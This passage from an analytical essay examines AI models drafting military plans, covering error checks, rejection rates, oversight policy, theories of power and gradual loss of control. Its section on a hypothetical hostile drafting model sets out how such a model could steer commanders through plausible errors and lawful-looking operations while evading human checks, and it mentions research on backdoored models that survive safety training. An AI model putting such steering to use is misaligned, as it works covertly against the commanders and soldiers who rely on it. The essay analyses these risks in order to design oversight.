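A small team can prepare another option without the model. Suppose the model's summary omits a vital report in 10 per cent of operations, and a team of two hurried officers reading for themselves omits it in 20 per cent. If the team's mistakes are independent of the model's, both will omit the report in only 2 per cent of operations. A second model might also have an omission rate of 10 per cent, but models share errors. At the correlation of 0.4 that Begin and colleagues measured between model families, both models would omit the report in 4.6 per cent of operations.

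So the less accurate reader can be the better check. But the advantage almost disappears if the officers' errors are even weakly correlated with the model's, for example because both rely on the same map. At a correlation of 0.2, the officers and the model would both omit the report 4.4 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as with two models.

At the river, two officers could split the 200 reports, read them in an hour and forty minutes, and then spend an hour sketching an option. That is a little over five hours of work between them. A second model would need minutes. The officers' work is wasted if they start from the same summary as everyone else, or if the chief of staff merges the two options before the colonel sees them, because she learns most from where the options differ.

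A red team looks for weaknesses in the plan instead of writing another. One officer might play the enemy commander and look for a way across that avoids both bridges. The captains recommend AI for red teaming and say that their executive officer's machine-generated questions made the staff's work more rigorous, but they don't describe any plan that changed because of those questions. Using a model takes few resources, while a human red team takes good officers away from planning. Either can fail by considering only the enemy described in the summary, or by raising a sound objection an hour before the order is due.

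Red teams could also test the flow of information. War on the Rocks warns that an enemy could deceive a headquarters without touching its software, by feeding the system decoy formations and false signals. Red teams could do the same in an exercise, or insert a true report like the one about the tracks and see whether it reaches the commander. After a few dozen attempts, the unit would have measured how often the system leaves out such reports, a figure the colonel at the river did not have.

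### Officers who can still plan

The captains advise units to assume that connections will fail, find out which tools work without them, and rehearse planning by hand. This preparation takes up exercise time and doesn't check any draft, but it makes a draft easier to refuse. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a drafter gains power when the fallback is bad, and a staff that has forgotten how to plan without software leaves its commander with a bad fallback.

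Rehearsals matter less if the experienced people have gone. The War on the Rocks article argues that AI should mainly replace people who produce information, and that headquarters should keep the officers who can challenge the AI. The pressure to cut staff is strong. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps used 20 people and an AI-enabled system for targeting work that took 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. One risk it lists of extending such systems to other tasks is pressure to cut the time or people needed for complex judgements.

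Keeping more people makes a command post bigger and easier for the enemy to find. An intelligence officer who can sense that something is missing from a summary has probably written hundreds of them, and the War on the Rocks article would cut that work. Retaining today's experts therefore protects commanders for perhaps one generation of officers, unless juniors keep doing some of the work by hand. The article calls for a pilot in one headquarters, which would be a good place to find out how much practice juniors need.

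### What a rejection rate would measure

A rejection rate is the number of drafts a commander rejects or substantially changes, divided by the number she receives for decision. "Substantially" needs a shared definition. Moving the main effort or changing a battalion's task should count, but correcting a unit's name shouldn't. Changes during earlier briefings should count too.

Even a well-defined rejection rate is ambiguous. Suppose two headquarters each receive 100 drafts and reject five. In the first, five drafts were faulty and the commander caught them all. In the second, 25 were faulty and the commander caught only five, so 20 faulty orders went out. A high rate is also ambiguous, since it may come from poor drafts or from a commander who distrusts good ones.

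Planting known faults in exercise drafts would distinguish the two headquarters, because the first commander would catch nearly all of them and the second about a fifth. The planted faults would have to include omissions as well as wrong grid references. The unit would also have to remove every fault before anyone acted on the plan, so the method suits exercises much better than war. Commanders who know they are being tested may search harder than usual, in which case the results would overstate how well they normally check plans.

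### Noticing a five-point shift

Rejection rates can't reveal a slant that commanders accept. For that, an army would have to compare what they choose with what they chose before. In the example of the thousand decisions, a model's drafts raised the share of forward defences from 50 to 55 per cent. If the army knows the old rate, the number of comparable decisions it needs to notice the change is approximately

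n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the share of forward defences hasn't changed. The 0.84 gives the army an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change to 55 per cent. In 780 decisions at the old rate of 50 per cent, the army would expect 390 forward defences, and the count would usually fall between about 363 and 417. At 55 per cent, it would expect 429.

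A headquarters that makes 20 such decisions a year would need 39 years to collect enough of them. Within one year, it could reliably detect only a very large shift, to about 80 per cent. Fifty headquarters that pooled their records would have enough decisions in just over nine months, though the vendor might have replaced the model by then.

The calculation assumes that the army knows the old rate exactly. If it had to estimate that rate from records, it would need about 1,565 decisions from before it started using the model and as many from afterwards. It would need still more because one colonel's decisions surely tend to resemble one another.

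Such records are hard to collect in war and even harder to compare. Headquarters rarely face the same decision twice, and a retreating army defends differently from an advancing one whatever its software suggests. Probasco and colleagues point out that combat data is scarce, and that units with poor communications may report their own position or status inaccurately. Changes in policy can also affect what commanders choose. In October 2026 the US Army issued *How the Army Fights*, a guide that emphasises manoeuvre by divisions and brigades, according to Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026). If commanders defended forward less often after reading it, the records would show a change that no model had caused.

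Exercises offer a better baseline, because many staffs can plan the same river defence and organisers can choose at random which staffs get the model. Somebody would have to record the decisions. War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) recommends capturing data about leaders' decision-making, chiefly to improve the algorithms. The same data could show whether the algorithms were changing how leaders make decisions.

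### What CSET recommends

Probasco and colleagues make five recommendations for AI that supports military decisions:

- Commanders should decide when, where and in what conditions a unit may use a system, and withdraw it if conditions change.
- Operators should train on it and, if their work involves lethal force, pass an examination.
- Leaders should certify units frequently, with routine logs of how people use the system and how well it works.
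- Each unit should have a Responsible AI officer, similar to a safety officer.
- That officer should document errors and harm, and the military should keep the reports in a central repository.

The report supports these measures with examples from older systems and research on human error, not with trials showing that the measures reduce mistakes. They would still help, because routine logs and a central repository are most of what pooled records need. But somebody has to notice that something went wrong before filing an incident report, and 50 extra forward defences in 1,000 would give nobody a reason to file one. The recommendations also concentrate on the system's operators, while the colonel at the river might never use it herself. Probasco and colleagues do address her position in one passage, which says that a tool for summarising reports for a trained intelligence officer shouldn't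 go to a senior commander who lacks the background to spot what it missed.

### What governments adopted in 2026

President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI on 5 June 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum requires systems to be robust and controllable, keeps commanders accountable, and orders an annual review of key guidance. Agencies are to bring in models from several vendors, which would make it easier to get a second model's opinion on a plan. They must also ensure that systems troops depend on are not modified without prior approval, which could stop the vendor of a shared drafting tool from quietly changing every headquarters' drafts at once. The fact sheet does not mention human-first planning, named validators or second teams.

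Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more careful stance than the administration took in 2025. They can both be partly right. Accountability and prior approval are real constraints, but neither constraint slows a staff down enough to notice what a model left out.

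Trump also gave the department 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the current directive doesn't cover software that gives commanders ranked courses of action. An update could cover it, though a directive about weapons is an odd place for rules on who writes a brigade's options. The most natural place is the Army's planning manual, FM 5-0, but it evidently had no such rules when the captains wrote, since they expect it to need a chapter on AI-enabled staff work eventually.

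Australia published a defence AI policy in March 2026 that requires lawful use, values-based principles and proportionate controls. The Cove's article criticises the policy for setting no operational standard for a commander who has 90 seconds to judge a machine's recommendation.

### When time is short

A commander planning a brigade's defence has more than 90 seconds, but speed is a main reason for buying the tools. Safeguards set up in advance withstand this time pressure best. Written limits, logs and rehearsals take no time during the operation, although they can't supply a report the colonel is missing.

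The safeguards that could give the commander a real alternative need either time or people. Forming her own concept before seeing the AI's options takes time, so a rushed commander will be tempted to skip it. A second planning team can work alongside the first and may not cause any delay, but it needs officers whom a shrinking headquarters may no longer have. An army that uses AI to save both time and staff will put both safeguards at risk.

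Some of the time saved could also go toward the checks. If a model cut the brigade's planning from 16 hours to 10, the colonel could spend two of the six hours saved on questions about the reports nobody used and still finish four hours early. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that a faster process rarely improves operations much unless the military also adapts who decides, who validates and how people oversee the work.

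Official incentives favour speed. The Department of War's January 2026 strategy includes the phrase "speed wins" and orders monthly reports on deployment speed and operational cycle times for its priority AI projects, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Agent Network is one of those projects. Depending on how the department defines a cycle, a headquarters that spent two hours asking what the software had left out could look worse in those reports than one that approved the first draft.

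## Does shaping the plan amount to command?

A language model can't hold command under American rules, but people who worry about AI drafting usually want to know whether a program could do what a commander does without the title. Five tests help separate command from influence over a plan: whether someone gives orders that others must obey, chooses the goals, gets people to comply when they object, adjusts the action as it unfolds, and answers for the result.

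A staff officer can occasionally pass nearly all of these tests. From August 1916, Erich Ludendorff was officially deputy to Paul von Hindenburg, the chief of the German General Staff. The Kaiser was still supreme commander and orders went out in his name, but Ludendorff largely ran the war. In July 1917 he and Hindenburg forced out the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, by threatening to resign. Ludendorff moved armies between fronts as the situation changed, and he lost his post in October 1918, when Germany was losing. Historians who call him Germany's real commander have good grounds.

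The intelligence officer at the river also had a large effect on a plan, but he came nowhere near command. He gave the battalions no orders and had no aims of his own. If the colonel had heard about the tractor tracks and decided to guard the bend, he couldn't have stopped her. (Hentsch on the Marne falls somewhere in between, since he gave an order and claimed Moltke's authority for it.)

The table applies the tests to five parties. The last is a hypothetical model with its own aims, hostile to the army that uses it. It drafts for many headquarters but needs human approval for everything it writes.

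| Test | Commander | Chief of staff | Plans officer | Drafting model today | Hostile model drafting for many headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives orders others must obey | Yes | To the staff; to units only with delegated authority | Only with delegated authority | No | No, though commanders may sign its words |
| Chooses the ends | Yes, within the mission from above | Advises | Advises | No, though it may draft a problem statement | Has its own, but must hide them |
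| Gets compliance against opposition | Yes | From the staff, not from the commander | No | No | No |
| Adjusts the action as it unfolds | Yes | Yes, in the commander's name | Drafts the changes | Only by producing new drafts | Only by producing new drafts |
| Answers for the result | Yes, for everything | For the staff's work | For his or her own work | No | No |

The best test of whether drafting a plan amounts to command is what happens when someone objects. If a battalion commander objects to an order, the colonel can repeat it, and he then has to carry it out. But when the colonel herself objects to a model's draft, the draft goes no further. A hostile model could submit another, but that one would also go ahead only if she didn't object.

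Battalions obey every sentence above the colonel's signature, including any a model wrote, which gives the drafter borrowed authority over thousands of people. But the colonel can take that authority back at any moment without the drafter's agreement. The Kaiser couldn't easily do the same with Ludendorff, who could threaten to resign because the Kaiser thought him irreplaceable. A headquarters whose staff had forgotten how to plan without their software would be in a similar position, although the leverage would belong to the vendor, or to anyone else able to switch the software off.

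The answers in the table would also change if an army let models issue instructions directly. Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer who wants the military to treat AI agents as subordinates, describes agents that create further agents and give them tasks no human wrote. Such an agent gives orders and adjusts the action, at least among machines. But Nichols points out that it can't answer for the result, because it has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. He would keep the commander who fielded it answerable for the tasks it is given. He also wants trial units to count the tasks that humans didn't write, which would show how far an army had moved from using AI as a drafter towards using it as something more like a deputy.

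### How political scientists define power

A drafter can lack command and still have power, depending on what power means. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), offers a definition that lends itself to calculation. One person's power over another is the change he makes in the probability that the other will do something:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability if the first person acts and p₂ is the probability if he doesn't. Dahl's example is a student who has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 per cent, so M is 0.98. A colonel's order to a battalion would score about as high.

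In the earlier example of a thousand decisions, a model's drafts raised the share of forward defences from 50 to 55 per cent, which gives an M of only 0.05. The slanted intelligence summary, which led a colonel to move her reserve 60 per cent of the time instead of never, scores 0.6. But a completely honest summary would have scored 0.3, because the enemy came north in 30 per cent of operations. Dahl's measure counts good advice as power, so a useful staff should score high on it.

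Dahl sees no valid way to put the size of an effect, the number of people and the range of their actions on one scale. His example compares his own power to get ten students to an exam on a Friday afternoon with the power of the police to stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the limit. By the same reasoning, we can't multiply the model's 0.05 by the number of headquarters and compare the total with what a general can do. A model with a slight influence on every brigade and a general with a strong influence on one division have different kinds of power, and nobody can say as a rule which has more.

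Dahl also considers who first proposes a policy. Suppose a company president is obeyed instantly whenever he announces a policy, but the head of sales suggested every one of those policies to him. Someone who looked only at the announcements would misjudge who runs the company. A headquarters could apply the same test by recording who, or what, first suggested each option. But proposing first isn't enough to show power, because a drafter may only be predicting what the boss wants. Dahl describes a senator who guesses how the majority will vote and always votes with it. His record makes him look very powerful, but he has no power. Likewise, a model that had learned one colonel's preferences might have every draft approved without changing any decision.

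Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut, started a long argument. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl examined decisions on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations, and judged the most influential people to be those whose proposals succeeded. Different people were most influential in each field. In the river case, that method would split the credit between the planner who proposed option A and the colonel, who could have vetoed it. It would reveal nothing about the bend, because nobody proposed anything there.

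Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made roughly this objection in 1962, arguing that power also includes the ability to keep a matter from coming up for decision. The tracks partly fit this description, since the colonel never got to decide what to do about them, but the intelligence officer wasn't suppressing anything. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate covert control from a general bias in how an institution works. The difference matters a great deal with drafting models, because an army that found a general bias would retrain or adjust the model, while covert control would mean that somebody, or something, was working against the army.

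In 1974, Steven Lukes added a third form of power, which is shaping what people want so that they never think of objecting. Officers who learn to plan on the same tool might come to prefer the sort of plan it writes, and sincerely approve such plans for the rest of their careers. This kind of influence would be the hardest to detect, because the officers would say they were content if surveyed. It is also the hardest to prove, because they might prefer those plans for being good.

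Lukes first held that power must harm the interests of the person subject to it. He dropped that requirement in 2005, accepting that teaching and parenting are forms of power, but he still required power to serve the interests of whoever holds it. On this view, if a language model has no interests, it could never have power, however many plans it changed, although the company selling it could. Baldwin prefers to define power without mentioning interests and then find out whom it serves. His approach works better here because investigators could measure a model's effect on commanders' choices without first settling whether the model has interests.

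These views conflict less than the usual account of the debate implies. According to Baldwin, Lukes concedes that Dahl's 1957 definition covers all three forms of power, and the argument was mainly about how to measure it. Optimists and sceptics about AI drafting differ in much the same way. Anyone can observe a commander refusing a plan, but somebody has to go back to the reports to find an option that never reached her.

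### When a signature isn't enough

Philosophers have asked what makes a decision the commander's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from autonomous weapons but intend their account to cover other automated decisions. They argue that a person can be part of a process without controlling it, because she may lack the information or options to influence what matters, as when her job is to press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

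They set two conditions, one of which is tracking. It requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but it relied on the snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures had snow. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system that tracks the right thing would still get the answer right if the circumstances changed.

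The river plan fails this condition because, even after the patrol reported tracks, it was the same as it would have been if the river had been too deep to cross at the bend. But this was the failure of an entirely human staff, and no headquarters responds to every relevant fact. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold of reliability but don't say what it is for a planning staff. An optimist could fairly ask only that the machine do no worse than the officers it replaces.

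Tracing requires that people can follow an outcome back to at least one human responsible for it. The standard example is a drunk driver who can't control the car when it crashes but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, before pilots rely on an aircraft's automatic systems, they have a duty to check that those systems will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot made the proper checks and the system still failed, its designers may be responsible. Likewise, a colonel who adopts an untested drafting tool is partly responsible for what it later leaves out, even if she could not have caught the omission at the time. If the vendor had concealed a known flaw, it would bear much of the responsibility.

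This differs from military accountability, which falls on the commander whatever she knew. The difference is clearest in cases of manipulation. Under the theory of responsibility that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on, a person who decides by tossing a coin is answerable for the result because she knew what she was relying on, but decisions that come from strong nudging or psychological manipulation are not fully the person's own. So a colonel who knowingly signs a draft unread is answerable for it, while one whom a hostile drafter had systematically misled would have a moral excuse.

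On their account, the reasons a system tracks can be those of designers, legislators or policymakers instead of the person using it. A drafting model that followed the Pentagon's priorities and ignored those of the colonel using it could therefore be under meaningful human control even though she had very little control over it. Officials who promise to keep a human in control should specify whether they mean the user or someone else, such as a policymaker.

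### Leaning and steering

A model leans if its drafts favour some choices without any human or machine intending it. Steering is deliberate only if the drafter chooses what to write in order to reach an aim. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sorts AI risks by features such as intent, and places gradual loss of control on the unintended side. It also attributes this risk to many AI systems rather than to one system causing one decisive event. If many models shared a habit of drafting plans that defend too far forward, that habit would fit this description.

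Whether a model's lean counts as power again depends on the definition. Dahl's 1957 measure ignored intent, so by that measure the extra 50 forward defences are an exercise of power. In 1976 he revised his definition to require that the powerful party's preferences cause the change. A model without preferences would then have no power, even though commanders would lose the same battles under either definition.

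Models' tendency to lean towards certain options is well documented in experiments. The evidence for deliberate steering is limited to results such as Anthropic's, which Nichols mentions. In that work, researchers trained models to behave badly in response to a hidden trigger, and the models kept that behaviour through safety training. Nobody seems to have documented a model deliberately steering a real headquarters.

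### What a hostile model could get by drafting

If a model had hostile aims but could only write drafts for people to approve, the harm it could do would depend on how many people had to go along with each draft and what they would need to notice to reject it.

An AI that drafts plans could most easily cause delay and misallocation. Fuel might go to the wrong depot, a reserve might sit on the wrong road, or a staff might spend three hours on an option that could never work. The colonel would have little reason to refuse such a plan. The people carrying it out would be most likely to notice the problem, such as the supply officer whose trucks arrive where nobody needs them. But they would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake, because headquarters often make mistakes like this. The officers at Fort Polk who found invented control measures in their drafts had good reason to treat them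 as errors.

The damage would be real but unreliable, because units improvise around bad plans and a misplaced reserve hurts only if the enemy attacks where it's missing. Repetition would also increase the model's risk of discovery. If each incident had an independent 2 per cent chance of making someone suspect the software itself, the chance of at least one such suspicion would pass 50 per cent after 35 incidents and reach 87 per cent after 100. A model drafting for many headquarters would reach those totals quickly. One discovery could also expose every copy if the headquarters reported it and someone compared the reports.

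A more worrying outcome is a lawful-looking operation that the commander wouldn't otherwise have chosen, such as a raid that makes a crisis worse or a defence that takes heavy losses to hold ground that doesn't matter. The human checks would mostly miss this problem. The operation would pass both the military lawyer's check that it is legal and the executive officer's check that the annexes agree with one another. The battalion commanders may think it unwise, but they have no right to refuse an order for that reason. Only the colonel could say that she would have preferred something different, and she would have to know about the alternative.

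In Dahl's terms, finding such an operation requires knowing p₂, the chance that she would have chosen it without the draft, and usually nobody knows that. A concept she had sketched before seeing the model's version would give at least a rough idea. Nichols also suggests putting a lawyer in each agent unit to set limits before missions, and he notes that military plans define in advance when to abort. Conditions like these wouldn't prevent a steered operation from starting, but they could stop one that was going badly, unless the hostile drafter had written them too.

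The operation would also have to fit the colonel's intent, the division's order and whatever she learned from people who didn't use the software. A hostile model drafting for several headquarters might be able to make their reports support one another, which no single staff officer could do. But copies of a model don't automatically have access to what the others have written, so to coordinate they would need common records or a disposition to act the same way in the same circumstances.

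An **openly hostile order**, such as one to fire on friendly troops or kill prisoners, would meet by far the most resistance. It would have to get past a section chief, the executive officer, the colonel, a battalion commander and the soldiers themselves. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping it, it would get through once in 100,000 attempts. But their checks probably aren't independent. American military law lets subordinates assume that an order is lawful unless it's patently illegal, and a battalion commander who sees the colonel's signature may think the colonel has already checked the order. If the other four all relied on one person's check, the order would get through once in ten attempts.

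People have also carried out terrible orders from other people. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese civilians, some of them on Lieutenant William Calley's direct orders, while a few soldiers refused. Still, an openly hostile order gives everyone who reads it a reason to stop, and whoever was behind the model would probably lose the use of it. A capable hostile model would therefore have little reason to write one, and an army that tested its drafting tools only for such orders would be testing for the least likely kind of attack.

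If machines carry out the orders, this protection no longer includes soldiers who can question them. A drone ordered to attack a friendly position will do so unless someone has built in a check. So the same drafting model becomes more dangerous as machines replace people in the later stages, even if its permissions never change.

### The argument about losing control of AI

People who disagree about AI risk in general also disagree about what it would mean for models to draft a military's plans. One of the main arguments for concern comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, which holds that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, without a sudden advance in AI or an openly hostile system. Institutions have looked after human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.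 As AI takes over those roles, people can put less pressure on institutions by withholding their work, taxes or military service.

An army is a good example, because even a ruler who ignores the public needs soldiers to obey. On this view, the tests of command could reassure people about the wrong thing. A drafting model might never pass any of the five, while staffs shrank, officers forgot how to plan and machines replaced the people who could refuse orders. Humans would then have less say over how wars went, even though nobody had handed over command.

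The argument describes what could happen rather than an observed trend, and most of it concerns whole societies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, and finds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Officers could lose practice even without further progress, because existing models can already draft much of a staff's paperwork, but replacing most soldiers would require much more progress. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't treat the outcome as inevitable, and it calls for research, regulation and international coordination to prevent it.

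The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, as they have with earlier technologies. They expect organisations to adopt it slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising it. They argue that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical settings long before anyone let it make consequential decisions.

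A sensible army would behave that way, and the Fort Polk brigade came fairly close. But drafting is a way around the safeguard, because a model that officially only helps with documents can affect a consequential decision without anyone assigning it that decision. An office might approve a summarising tool after a few weeks of use on routine memos and then find it summarising patrol reports. The Pentagon is also under pressure to deploy quickly, so a theory that expects caution fits it poorly.

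Even people who see AI as a normal technology may expect a lot of deference to it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, describes an interview in which Narayanan apparently foresaw company bosses leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. This is a critic's paraphrase and may not reflect what he meant. If the paraphrase is roughly right, the two sides agree more about how much people will defer to AI than about whether a boss who can always overrule it is still in control.

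James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, goes much further than either in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026). He predicts that after 2030, AI will entirely control at least the decisive first engagements of a war, and that any country keeping humans in the loop will lose. Software agents would run the battle and reassign drones in fractions of a second, with higher-level agents overruling lower ones. People would decide whether to start the war, though Lacey thinks systems must be ready to defend themselves without permission. The only other human contribution would be the commanders' intent, which he calls "humanity's last order."

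His commander would still choose the goals and answer for the result. But once the fighting began, she would give no orders and couldn't adjust anything. She would have less command than the colonel at the river, and the machines would do several of the things that define command.

Lacey's forecast depends on AI matching humans at every mental task, and he suggests that a version specialised for war could arrive by Christmas. He also assumes that the systems remain aligned, meaning that they do what their users intend. He admits that they might fail in situations outside their training, and he expects ordinary troops to remain necessary. Some of the decisions he considers, such as how to defend a computer network against a machine-speed attack, would leave no time for human approval. Deciding whether to hold a river for three days does leave time, so a country could automate network defence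 without automating that decision.

His division of labour is weakest at the intent. AI-human teams would write it, running thousands of simulations and offering the most promising options to staff officers, so software would already have narrowed the options for the one decision he leaves to people. He also expects the document to run to tens of thousands of pages, since it would have to spell out the moral limits that people now trust human commanders to observe. At two minutes a page, a commander would need about 670 hours to read 20,000 pages, or nearly three months of eight-hour days with no days off, so she would almost certainly approve it from a summary.
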